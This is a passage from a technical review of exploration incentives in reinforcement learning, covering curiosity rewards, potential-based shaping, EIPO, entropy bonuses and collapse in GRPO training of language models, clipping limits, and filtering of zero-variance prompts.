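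A small curiosity reward that never ends can outweigh the reward for reaching a goal. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, so a curiosity reward of 0.01 per step forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as reaching the maze's goal immediately.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the distraction in a grid world with 371 states, counting the different states of the noise. PPO with an RND bonus visited 91% of them, compared with 36% for SGCRL, a goal-conditioned method. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room, and continued to do so after it had found the goal, so the task reward did not fully override the curiosity reward. However, the noise lowered the RND agent's success rate only modestly, by about 11%. It lowered SGCRL's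 by about 8%, so much of the loss may have come from the noise making the task harder for any method.

The noisy-TV problem also arises naturally in games. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount that agents playing Montezuma's Revenge with an RND bonus tend to seek out dangerous situations, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops one remedy, which is to reward learning progress, meaning the improvement in the agent's predictions. Watching a television that shows pure noise then earns the agent nothing, because its predictions of the noise do not improve. Another option is to change the novelty measure's input. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30 × 30 grid in which half the cells display freshly drawn random pixels. A measure that takes only the cell's coordinates as input is unaffected by the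 random pixels, but someone has to know in advance that the coordinates matter.

### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

A different approach restricts the form of the extra reward so that it cannot make a worse policy look better. The classic failure is a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle agent, rewarded for driving towards the goal and not penalized for driving away, rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote the experiment and reduce it to a small example. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a move towards the goal earns an extra 3. Moving one step forward and one step back then yields (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. Without discounting, an agent can repeat this forever and collect more than it would by reaching the goal.

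Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Their theorem holds that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. One way to see why is to add up the extra reward over an attempt of $T$ steps:

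$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If attempts end in a state with zero potential, or continue forever with $\gamma<1$ and bounded potentials, the final term vanishes and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. In the bicycle example, a step back now carries an extra penalty of 3, and going forward and back yields (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as with no shaping.

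Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except scaling all of it by a positive factor, can make the agent prefer a suboptimal policy in some environment.

A novelty bonus does not have the required form. Without discounting, potential differences around any loop add up to zero, but a novelty bonus is never negative, so the bonuses around a loop through unfamiliar states add up to a positive total. The bonus for a state also depends on the agent's whole training history, whereas $\Phi$ in the original theorem is a fixed function of the state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, therefore warns that an uncorrected novelty bonus can lead the agent to favour novelty over finishing the task.

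The guarantee that a potential-based term cannot change the ranking of policies also limits its use when the task reward gives no signal. All the rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so without discounting the term adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each total, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. An algorithm that compares only totals therefore cannot use such a term to break a tie between failed attempts.

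Potential-based shaping can still help algorithms that assign credit step by step. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding such a term has the same effect on a learner's updates as changing its initial estimates of how good each action is. The term's usefulness therefore depends on how good a starting point the potentials provide. Klassen notes that the optimal values would be a good choice because they would make learning easy. However, nobody has these values for a task that the agent has never completed.

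Researchers have tried to convert curiosity rewards into the safe form. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extended the theorem to potentials that depend on more than the current state and gave a conversion that keeps the optimal policies. The agent collects curiosity rewards during an episode, and the conversion subtracts the accumulated amount at the last step. Forbes and colleagues tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, along with a generalized version and a method that fades the bonus out on a schedule. None did better than plain RND, which doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. They conclude that the existing methods are effectively unsuitable for long episodes that demand a lot of exploration.

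Their own method, ADOPS, changes the curiosity reward only where it would make the agent prefer an action that the task reward alone would not favour, or reject one that it would. ADOPS outperformed plain RND in the same game. It decides when to intervene using a critic's estimate of future task reward, which is largely uninformative before the first success. The correction can limit curiosity after that point, but it cannot guide exploration before then.

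### A constraint that puts the task first

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, leave the curiosity reward as it is and adjust its weight during training. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), maximizes the combined reward only among policies that earn as much task reward as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_{\text{mix}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

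$J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected discounted task reward, and $J_{\text{mix}}$ adds the curiosity reward to it. Among policies that earn the same task reward, the agent may choose one with more curiosity reward, but it may not give up any task reward to get it.

Nobody knows the best achievable task reward in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a moving benchmark. A multiplier $\alpha\ge 0$ enforces the constraint. The mixed policy trains on

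$$(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{curiosity}}$$

and the multiplier moves according to the gap between the two policies, with step size $\eta$:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\eta\,\big[J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{mix}})-J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{task}})\big]$$

If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the benchmark, the bracket is negative and $\alpha$ rises, giving the task more weight. If it earns more, curiosity is evidently helping, and $\alpha$ falls. The researchers started $\alpha$ at 0.5 in every game, with a step size of 0.005.

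The two policies share their image-processing layers and take turns collecting data. To use fewer samples, EIPO estimates each policy's return from the other's attempts, which works only while the two stay similar. EIPO switches between them when the objective stops improving, because switching at every iteration hurt performance.

A small navigation task shows the intended behaviour. The goal is at the top of the map, and dots appear at random places along a bottom corridor, which keeps the corridor novel. The dots distracted the RND agents, which did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. EIPO did slightly better than both. Its multiplier fell for about the first half million steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

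The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method. It measured the probability that a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game, counting ties as half. This probability was 0.49 for RND against the task reward alone, so adding a curiosity reward with a fixed coefficient made no difference on average. It was 0.65 for EIPO (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). EIPO also beat a version of RND whose coefficient shrank on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59.

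Results differ greatly between games, which the averages don't show. The table includes a variant of RND that rescales the task reward by its running spread, because EIPO builds on that variant.

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, task reward rescaled | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,884 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |
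| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
| Adventure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −2.7 | −6.1 | −0.3 |

James Bond is the paper's main example of a game where curiosity lowers the score and EIPO recovers it. But most of the recovery came from rescaling the task reward, which alone brought RND back to the task-only agent's score. Star Gunner is better evidence for the constraint, since rescaling hardly helped there and EIPO scored about three times as much. In Gopher, plain RND more than doubled the task-only score, but EIPO lost that gain.

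The researchers treat the games where RND beats the task reward alone as the hard ones for exploration. On these games, EIPO had a slightly higher mean score than plain RND, RND with the rescaled task reward and RND with the shrinking coefficient, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. EIPO scored far higher than an unconstrained method that keeps a curious policy close to a task-only one. EIPO's main advantage over RND is thus that it limits the harm of curiosity on games where the task reward is easy to find. On hard games, it keeps most of the benefit of curiosity without clearly adding to it.

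Before any task reward has arrived, EIPO cannot regulate curiosity. Both policies have a return of zero, so every policy satisfies the constraint and the gap that drives $\alpha$ is zero. The value of $\alpha$ would not matter anyway, because it multiplies a task reward of zero. The mixed policy therefore follows curiosity at full strength, which is consistent with the case for curiosity, but nothing checks whether this is bringing it closer to a task reward. In the navigation task, the early fall in $\alpha$ must have come from occasional rewards or from errors in the estimated gap. Curiosity can also fail to find any reward. In Adventure and Pitfall, every method scored zero or slightly below, so EIPO had no successes to use in applying the constraint.

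EIPO can also fall short after the first success. Its gains were less consistent when the curiosity reward was based on prediction error instead of RND. In the game Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, which raises the prediction error and so rewards the agent for dying. EIPO narrowed the resulting gap to the agent trained only on the task reward. It performed poorly in Enduro, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its inability to switch curiosity off completely.

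### Weights that depend on the state

Nguyen and Nguyen weight the curiosity reward separately for each state. Their method, ACWI, trains a small network to output a weight $w(s)$ and adds $c\,w(s)\,r_{\text{curiosity}}$ to the task reward, with $c$ fixed at 0.001 and $w$ between 0.1 and 2. The network is trained to maximize the correlation between the weighted curiosity reward in a state and the discounted task reward that follows. The curiosity reward therefore gets more weight in states where exploration has tended to lead to success.

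ACWI was tested against five fixed coefficients in five small grid worlds. In the four with some structure, such as a key that opens a door, ACWI performed best or nearly best, learned faster early on, and varied less between runs. In the two structured environments with plotted weights, most weights had fallen close to the minimum by the end of training, so the influence of curiosity shrank once the agents had learned the task.

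The fifth environment was a large empty room with a goal square. Most attempts earned no reward, so the correlation had no signal, and a regularizing penalty held the weights near their starting value. ACWI had no clear advantage over a fixed coefficient until the agent first reached the goal. The choice of $c$ probably also mattered little before then, because the method normalizes advantages to unit variance.

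EIPO and ACWI therefore have the same limit. Both use the task reward to judge how much weight to give curiosity, and when that reward is absent, both let curiosity lead by default. Neither method strengthens the original argument for doing so, which holds when novelty happens to lead to the task reward.

In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) instead shrink the auxiliary bonus when the task reward is absent. They reward the agent for actions that were common in its own best past episodes, and scale this bonus to the average size of the task reward in the current batch. If the batch has no task reward, the scale drops to a floor of 0.0001, though an implementation that rescales advantages to unit spread could make even this small bonus large again. The method reached a median of 148% of human performance on 49 Atari games, but it amplifies rare successes and does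 not search for the first one.

### Curiosity about text

The maze result does not transfer easily to language models. An agent that keeps entering unfamiliar rooms will eventually enter the ninth, but a model that keeps writing unfamiliar answers to a mathematics problem may never reach the correct one, because the number of possible wrong answers is practically unlimited. The designer also has to decide what counts as new. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists methods based on counts, RND, numerical summaries of an answer's meaning, and the model's internal states.

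Counting failed when Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried it. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and sorted these into cells, planning to pay more for answers in rarely used cells. Most answers landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts could not distinguish one line of reasoning from another. They turned to the model's surprise at its own answer $y$ of $T$ tokens:

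$$B(x,y)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The bonus is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. The paper proves that it favours unusual answers among correct ones and penalizes confident answers most among wrong ones. On the AIME mathematics competition, models trained with the paper's methods scored about 3 points higher than those trained the standard way.

The bonus has a weakness similar to the noisy television problem. Burda and colleagues warned that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress, and a language model samples its own tokens. Apart from the division by length, the average of $B$ over the model's own answers is the entropy of its answer distribution, just as the average surprise at a random transition is the entropy of that transition. The model can therefore raise its average bonus by writing less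 predictably. Dai and colleagues warn that an unconstrained bonus might reward surprising text of low quality, but they do not report a run in which this happened.

As a safeguard, they limit the bonus to a fraction of the task reward:

$$\tilde r=r+\omega_t\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\;\lambda B\Big)$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the fraction, $\lambda$ scales the bonus, and the weight $\omega_t$ typically shrinks over training. If wrong answers score 0, the limit is also zero, so curiosity contributes nothing when every answer in a group is wrong, which is where the case for it is strongest.

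If wrong answers score −1, the limit keeps the bonus small in the reward but not in a GRPO update. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, $\omega_t$ is 1 and the limit is 0.2. If four answers have a scaled bonus of 0.1 and the other four reach the limit, the total rewards are −0.9 and −0.8, and the advantages after standard-deviation normalization are −1 and +1. Wrong and right answers get these same advantages in an evenly split group. The limit preserves the sign of the reward, as its designers intended, but that sign is lost when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Shrinking $\omega_t$ over time does not help, because the normalization cancels $\omega_t$ too.

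Dai and colleagues also propose a version for PPO, which measures curiosity as the disagreement between several critics. It limits the curiosity bonus to a fraction of the task advantage at each token. The bonus is therefore zero wherever that advantage is zero, so curiosity again can't guide training on its own.

Two other methods guard against specific ways of getting the bonus without useful exploration. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) trains a model without reference answers and rewards unlikely reasoning steps, with a penalty that stops a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating the reward. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the measure stays fixed as the model changes. It averages surprise over the 100 most surprising tokens in an answer and gives a bonus only to correct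 answers, based on how they compare with other correct answers to the same prompt. Random text therefore gets no bonus, and neither does any attempt at a problem the model has never solved.

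## The case against a fixed entropy bonus

An entropy bonus rewards much the same thing as the surprise bonus that Dai and colleagues tried, but it is usually added to the loss, so it applies to every prompt, and it does not fade as the model gains experience. Critics argue that a constant coefficient is either too small to keep a model exploring or large enough to turn its answers into noise. Prompts without a task signal are central to their argument because the task gradient is the main thing that counteracts the bonus.

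### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy by itself. Each success makes the tokens that led to it more probable, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and settles on an ever narrower set of answers. Researchers call this entropy collapse. The practitioner's report *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a typical case from training Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Without entropy control, average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, and the agent stopped improving.

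Entropy collapse also produces zero-variance prompts, because nearly identical rollouts tend to earn the same reward. A modest bonus can therefore restore some task signal by making rollouts vary again on problems the model sometimes solves. On a problem far beyond the model's ability, more varied answers are still all wrong, so the bonus keeps acting with no task signal to oppose it.

### The best policy when every answer scores the same

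Consider a single choice among $n$ tokens, where token $a$ leads to an expected task reward $r(a)$. With an entropy coefficient $\alpha$, training maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\;-\;\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ equals the same constant. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{e^{r(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\alpha}}$$

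If one token has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, a small bonus does no harm. At $\alpha=0.005$, the best policy makes the right token $e^{200}$ times as likely as any other. If all tokens have the same reward, including zero, the exponentials cancel and $\pi^*(a)=1/n$. The best policy is then uniform for any positive coefficient, and under plain gradient descent a smaller coefficient only slows the policy's approach to uniform.

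A language model has so many tokens to choose from that an entropy bonus substantially rewards spreading even a little probability across them. A uniform choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 has an entropy of 11.9, compared with the 0.188 at which Verma's agent started. If a model that was certain of one token moves 1% of its probability evenly onto all the others, its entropy rises by 0.18, compared with 0.06 if there were only one alternative token. But with a 1% chance of a stray token at each position, a 1,000-token answer avoids stray tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts.

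Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* that the accumulated bonus also grows with the length of the answer, and that each uncertain token makes the following ones more uncertain. The original GRPO formula averages the task term over an answer's tokens. If the entropy term is an average over the same tokens, training in effect weighs the task reward for the whole answer against $\alpha$ times the sum of the entropies. At a coefficient of 0.001, a thousand tokens of uniform noise would receive a total bonus of 11.9, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

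Most runs at that coefficient do not end in noise, so something other than the optimum must prevent this. One likely reason is that the entropy gradient is weak while the model is confident. Suppose a model favours one token and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the vocabulary. The entropy gradient with respect to the logits (the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities) is about 68 times as strong when the other tokens hold 10% of the probability as when they hold 0.1%. Entropy can therefore rise slowly at first and then very fast.

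Failed answers could speed this up, because once stray tokens make every rollout in a group wrong, the group provides no task gradient to suppress them. This feedback follows from the formulas, but nobody appears to have isolated it in an experiment.

### Three reports of exploding entropy

The clearest evidence that an entropy coefficient does not carry over between datasets comes from *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral. Mistral trained 3-billion-parameter models with the same coefficient on two datasets. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was only mathematics, but rose sharply when the data also included code. The company stopped using the bonus because it was unstable.

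Missing task signal could explain the difference. A program earned the correctness reward only if it passed all its tests, and the Mistral team says this left many code rollouts with too little variation in reward to be useful. However, the team's standard pipeline removes groups with zero advantage before each update, and they do not say whether the 3-billion-parameter runs also used this filter. If those runs did, the bonus never acted on the removed groups and the explosion must have another cause. For example, code may contain more tokens that do not affect the result, such as variable names and comments. The task reward would do little to counter the bonus on those tokens, even in a group with both successes and failures.

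Jiang and colleagues varied the coefficient instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the bonus hardly affected entropy, which collapsed early. With 0.005, entropy had exploded by step 40. The probabilities for the first token of an answer were then almost uniform over the vocabulary, and the text was largely meaningless. Nearly every position in an answer had high entropy, whereas before training only a few tokens did, mostly words such as "To" and "Then" that begin a step of reasoning.

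At 128 prompts per step, the model had by then seen only about a ninth of its training problems, so if missing task signal contributed, it probably came from problems that were still too hard. The untrained model averaged only 21.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw entropy explode late in training with a coefficient of 0.001, which had been too weak for Jiang and colleagues. They describe the resulting text as disordered and incoherent. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 examples from a target field, such as medicine or physics, and 384 general ones. With batches of 128, a pass through the data takes just over three steps, so the model trains on each example about 60 times in 200 steps. By then it may well have been answering many of them correctly on every rollout, which would leave the bonus unopposed by the task reward.

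The bonus hurt test scores less than the description suggests. With it, the model scored 42.8% in medicine, 34.4% in physics and 38.3% in code. Without it, training on the 32 examples and randomly chosen general ones gave 42.0%, 33.9% and 35.9%. But the runs with the bonus probably used the general examples that the researchers had selected for their own method. Those examples gave 43.0%, 35.3% and 37.4% without any entropy term, so if the runs did use them, the bonus helped only in code.

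### Whether any constant bonus can be stable

Verma makes the strongest claim, that a single bonus applied to all tokens has no stable setting. The pressure towards collapse changes during training while the bonus stays the same, so a coefficient that balances it at step 50 may be too small at step 200 or too large at step 400.

The evidence against a fixed entropy bonus comes from two runs of the search agent. With the larger bonus, entropy exploded and the output became incoherent. Verma gives conflicting accounts of the run with the smaller bonus. One summary table records that the pressure towards collapse returned, while another lists a slower explosion with a temporary peak in accuracy. Two coefficients cannot rule out all the others, and if entropy exploded in both runs, a still smaller bonus might have worked.

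The formula for the optimal policy also contradicts the strict form of the claim. As long as the tokens' rewards stay fixed and different, each coefficient has a definite optimal policy, and a small coefficient keeps that policy close to always choosing the best token. The claim becomes plausible when the differences in reward disappear on some prompts during training, because the optimal policy on those prompts is then uniform, even with a coefficient that worked well before.

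A weaker version of the claim has better support. Jiang and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.001 too small and 0.005 too large, and they report no results for a plain bonus between those values. A usable value may exist in that range, but the other two reports suggest that a developer would have to retune it for each model and dataset.

None of these reports gives the share of prompts without task signal during an explosion in a run with a bonus. Verma describes variance vanishing within groups, but in the run without a bonus. The explosions are therefore consistent with the explanation but don't test it. The sweep of entropy and KL strengths in *RAGEN-2* comes closer to a test, because Wang and colleagues measured gradients alongside reward variance. A direct test would keep the coefficient and the data fixed and exclude zero-variance prompts from the entropy term only.

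### Clipping changes entropy too

GRPO puts pressure on entropy even without a bonus. It usually makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts, and it limits how far each token's probability can move from its value when the rollout was sampled. A token's gradient becomes zero once its probability rises above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ times that value if its advantage is positive, or falls below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ times that value if its advantage is negative. Both $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ are usually 0.2.

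These limits mostly affect rare tokens. A token's probability cannot rise by 20% from 0.9, because it would exceed 1, but it can easily do so from 0.001. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by stopping rare tokens in successful answers from becoming common, while the lower limit raises it by keeping rare tokens in failed answers from disappearing.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect by replacing the task reward with random numbers. For a simplified form of the update, they showed that the change in entropy is then approximately proportional to

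$$p\,(\bar s_{\text{low}}-H)\;-\;q\,(\bar s_{\text{high}}-H)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of choosing a token that has passed the lower and upper limits, respectively, and $\bar s$ is the average surprise, $-\log\pi$, of such tokens. Entropy $H$ is the average surprise over all tokens. Clipped tokens are mostly rare, so both brackets are positive and the two limits have opposite effects.

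The result depends on the model being confident at most positions. In a Qwen2.5-3B model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. Clipping had no such effect in a randomly initialized model, whose choices are nearly uniform.

In training runs with random rewards, the usual symmetric clipping limits lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Park and colleagues also compared single AdamW updates that differed only in their clipping, and found that the upper limit lowered entropy by about three times as much as the lower limit raised it.

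A reward that carries no information can thus still make a model more deterministic. In a zero-variance group, clipping has this effect only if an auxiliary reward, such as one for format or length, creates advantages to clip. The right size for an entropy bonus therefore also depends on the clipping limits. Jiang and colleagues had already raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28 when entropy exploded with a bonus of 0.005, so both settings were pushing entropy up.

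### Changing the clipping limits

Because clipping lowers entropy, many developers raise the upper clipping limit instead of adding a bonus. This loosens a restriction on successful answers and adds no gradient on prompts where the task reward gives no signal. In the Mistral experiments, a higher limit maintained entropy when training on mathematics. Entropy fell when training on mathematics plus code, where it had risen out of control with the bonus. For their main model, the team adjusted the limit by hand between 0.26 and 0.28 during training. They also found that adding "Be as casual and as long as you want" to the prompt raised entropy.

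Park and colleagues removed the upper limit entirely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Without the limit, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, but average accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%.

In a separate test without the lower limit, which applies to failed answers, the model solved 50.2% of problems at least once and had an average accuracy of 35.6%, although the results varied widely between runs. Suppressing the tokens of failed answers too quickly may thus leave a model with fewer alternatives. Developers can adjust the two limits independently to treat successes and failures differently without an entropy bonus.

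A higher upper limit does not always prevent entropy collapse. In the runs by Jiang and colleagues, entropy collapsed with the limit at 0.28 and no other control. In Verma's search agent, the higher limit only delayed the collapse. It had a limited effect on entropy in the small-data experiments by Liu, Hu and colleagues.

Verma's preferred remedy, Clip-Cov, blocks the update on a small fraction of the tokens that have both a high probability and a high advantage (0.02% in Verma's run). These tokens narrow the distribution fastest. Because Clip-Cov works through the advantage, it too adds nothing on a zero-variance prompt. With Clip-Cov and no bonus, the search agent's entropy settled at around 0.73 and drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750.

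That run does not show that Clip-Cov was responsible. Verma had also changed the reward, and entropy also stayed up in a run without Clip-Cov, although its accuracy moved erratically. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, Clip-Cov scored slightly lower than training with no entropy control.

### Setting a target and choosing the tokens

Jiang and colleagues keep an entropy term but give it a target. Their method, SIREN, penalizes the squared distance between the current average entropy $\bar H$ and its value at the start of training, $H_0$. The gradient of this term is

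$$-\beta\,\nabla_\theta(\bar H-H_0)^2=2\beta\,(H_0-\bar H)\,\nabla_\theta\bar H$$

which is an entropy bonus with a coefficient that adjusts itself. With $\beta=0.005$, an entropy 0.2 below the target gives an effective coefficient of 0.002. At the target the coefficient is zero, and above it the term lowers entropy. Without a task signal, the term therefore pulls the model towards its initial entropy instead of towards uniform noise.

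SIREN also restricts the entropy term to the most probable tokens at each position, so unlikely tokens contribute nothing to it. The term includes only the highest-entropy positions in each answer. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first column counts a problem as solved if the most common answer among several attempts is correct.

| Training method | Majority answer | Average accuracy |
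|---|---|---|
| No entropy control | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Fixed bonus of 0.001 | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 48.2 | 43.0 |
| Updates on high-entropy tokens only | 49.8 | 43.3 |
| Entropy target on all tokens | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| SIREN (target and selected tokens) | 54.6 | 46.1 |

The target matters more for stability than the choice of tokens does. With token selection but no target, entropy rose too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001, and average accuracy fell to 30.6%. This may be because averaging over fewer positions gives each one more weight.

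SIREN's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. More than half of its 4.8-point advantage in majority answers over the next-best earlier method comes from four problems in the AIME competition. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test problems, which inflates scores and favours methods whose results fluctuate.

A target for the batch's average entropy may also fail to keep answers varied. Entropy is easiest to raise on prompts with no task gradient, so a model could meet the target by answering unsolved problems more randomly while its other answers keep narrowing. Restricting the term to probable tokens limits the damage, but Jiang and colleagues do not report entropy separately for solved and unsolved prompts.

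HEAL, the method of Liu, Hu and colleagues, records how entropy rises and falls over each answer. An answer in the target field gets a reward of 1 if its pattern is more similar to that of an answer to a general question than to that of any other answer in the target field. With this reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 44.7% in medicine, 37.2% in physics and 41.3% in code, higher than with the fixed bonus or a higher clipping limit in all three.

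However, this moves the entropy term into the reward and makes it as large as the reward for a correct answer. A wrong answer with the favoured pattern gets the same reward as a right answer without it, and when every answer in a group is wrong, the advantages depend only on the pattern. Judging by the scores, this appears to have done no net harm in these experiments, but the design does not prevent such harm.

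### When a bonus still helps

SIREN's results count against a fixed entropy bonus. Compared with no entropy control, a fixed bonus lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points on a smaller Qwen model and 0.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B, and it added only 0.3 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. Defenders of entropy bonuses can cite SIREN itself, which also had the highest average scores on the smaller Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B.

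A small constant bonus is easier to defend where a training signal is always present. Verma calls a global bonus unstable but recommends one of 0.0001 for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the answers and learns from a stronger teacher model's probabilities for each token. The bonus is meant to keep the student from copying the teacher so closely that its answers lose all variety. Even when every answer is wrong, the teacher's probabilities still discourage stray tokens, whereas a right-or-wrong reward compared within a group gives no signal.

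## The case for leaving prompts without task signal out of the update

Retuning a coefficient, setting an entropy target or changing the clipping limit leaves zero-variance prompts in the batch. Other researchers remove these prompts because they think a prompt that currently gives no task signal should not change the model, even through auxiliary terms. A prompt can return later, once the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

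### Two reasons for the same filter

He, Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models for Skywork AI on mathematics and coding problems scored right or wrong (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, May 2025). They included only groups with non-zero advantages in their batches because, they noted, responses in a zero-advantage group add nothing to the policy loss but can still affect the KL or entropy loss. The relative weight of those losses then rises, which may make training less stable.

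Before training, they also removed problems that the starting model always or never solved. At the start of each later stage, they removed problems that the model had solved on every attempt in the previous stage.

He and colleagues at Skywork left the KL penalty out of their final recipe because it held back test scores in the later stages. The recipe includes an entropy bonus, whose coefficient adjusts to keep entropy above a target, so the filter guards only against that bonus. They tested six parts of the recipe separately, but not this filter, so their reason for it rests on the form of the loss rather than an experiment.

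Two months earlier, *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, had introduced almost the same filter for efficiency. Prompts without signal take up places in the batch, which leaves a smaller and noisier gradient. DAPO's dynamic sampling generates answers to extra prompts and discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) likewise presents dynamic sampling as a way to fix instability caused by zero gradients. DAPO's objective has no KL or entropy term, so the filter could not have been protecting the model from either term.

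Dynamic sampling raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the five changes that took plain GRPO from 30% to 50%. The ByteDance team added the changes one after another, so the 8-point gain may partly depend on the earlier changes.

DAPO does have an auxiliary term in the reward, a penalty of up to 1 for answers near or over the length limit. In an all-fail group, normalization would turn this penalty into full-sized advantages. The filter removes such a group because it counts correct answers. A filter on the total reward would keep it. (Wang's experiment with prediction rewards also includes a filtered run.)

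### Dropping a group, or only its auxiliary loss

A developer can also keep a zero-variance group in the batch and set only its auxiliary loss to zero. Let $q$ again be the share of prompts without task signal, $g$ the average task gradient of the other prompts, and $a$ the average auxiliary gradient in the loss.

| Treatment of zero-variance prompts | Batch gradient | Auxiliary weight relative to task |
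|---|---|---|
| Keep them | $(1-q)\,g+a$ | $1/(1-q)$ times nominal |
| Mask their auxiliary loss | $(1-q)(g+a)$ | nominal |
| Drop them and average over the rest | $g+a$ | nominal |
| Replace them with informative prompts | $g+a$, with less noise | nominal |

Masking and dropping prompts update the model in the same direction, but dropping makes the gradient $1/(1-q)$ times as large, which acts like a higher learning rate under plain gradient descent. Adam cancels most of this difference if $q$ changes slowly. Both methods address Skywork's concern, but only replacing the prompts adds task information, which was DAPO's aim. Masking the loss has no effect on an auxiliary term in the reward, because that term acts through the advantage.

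*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested dropping prompts without replacing them. Performance levelled off at a higher value when the loss included only prompts whose rewards varied across responses. If the loss had no auxiliary terms, the filter changed only the loss's divisor, so the benefit would have to come from larger steps.

In *SPOGW*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write workflows, which are sequences of calls to other language models. They applied a KL penalty only to responses with a positive advantage, because they saw no reason to hold the model close to its own bad answers. No response in a zero-variance group has a positive advantage, so these groups get no KL penalty.

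The score on the coding benchmark HumanEval was 96.2% with the masked penalty, 95.4% with the same penalty unmasked, and 94.9% with no penalty. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the mask's gain is about one problem. Cui and colleagues had already selected training groups with high reward variance, so the gain must come mostly from mixed groups.

### Agents that stop responding to the input

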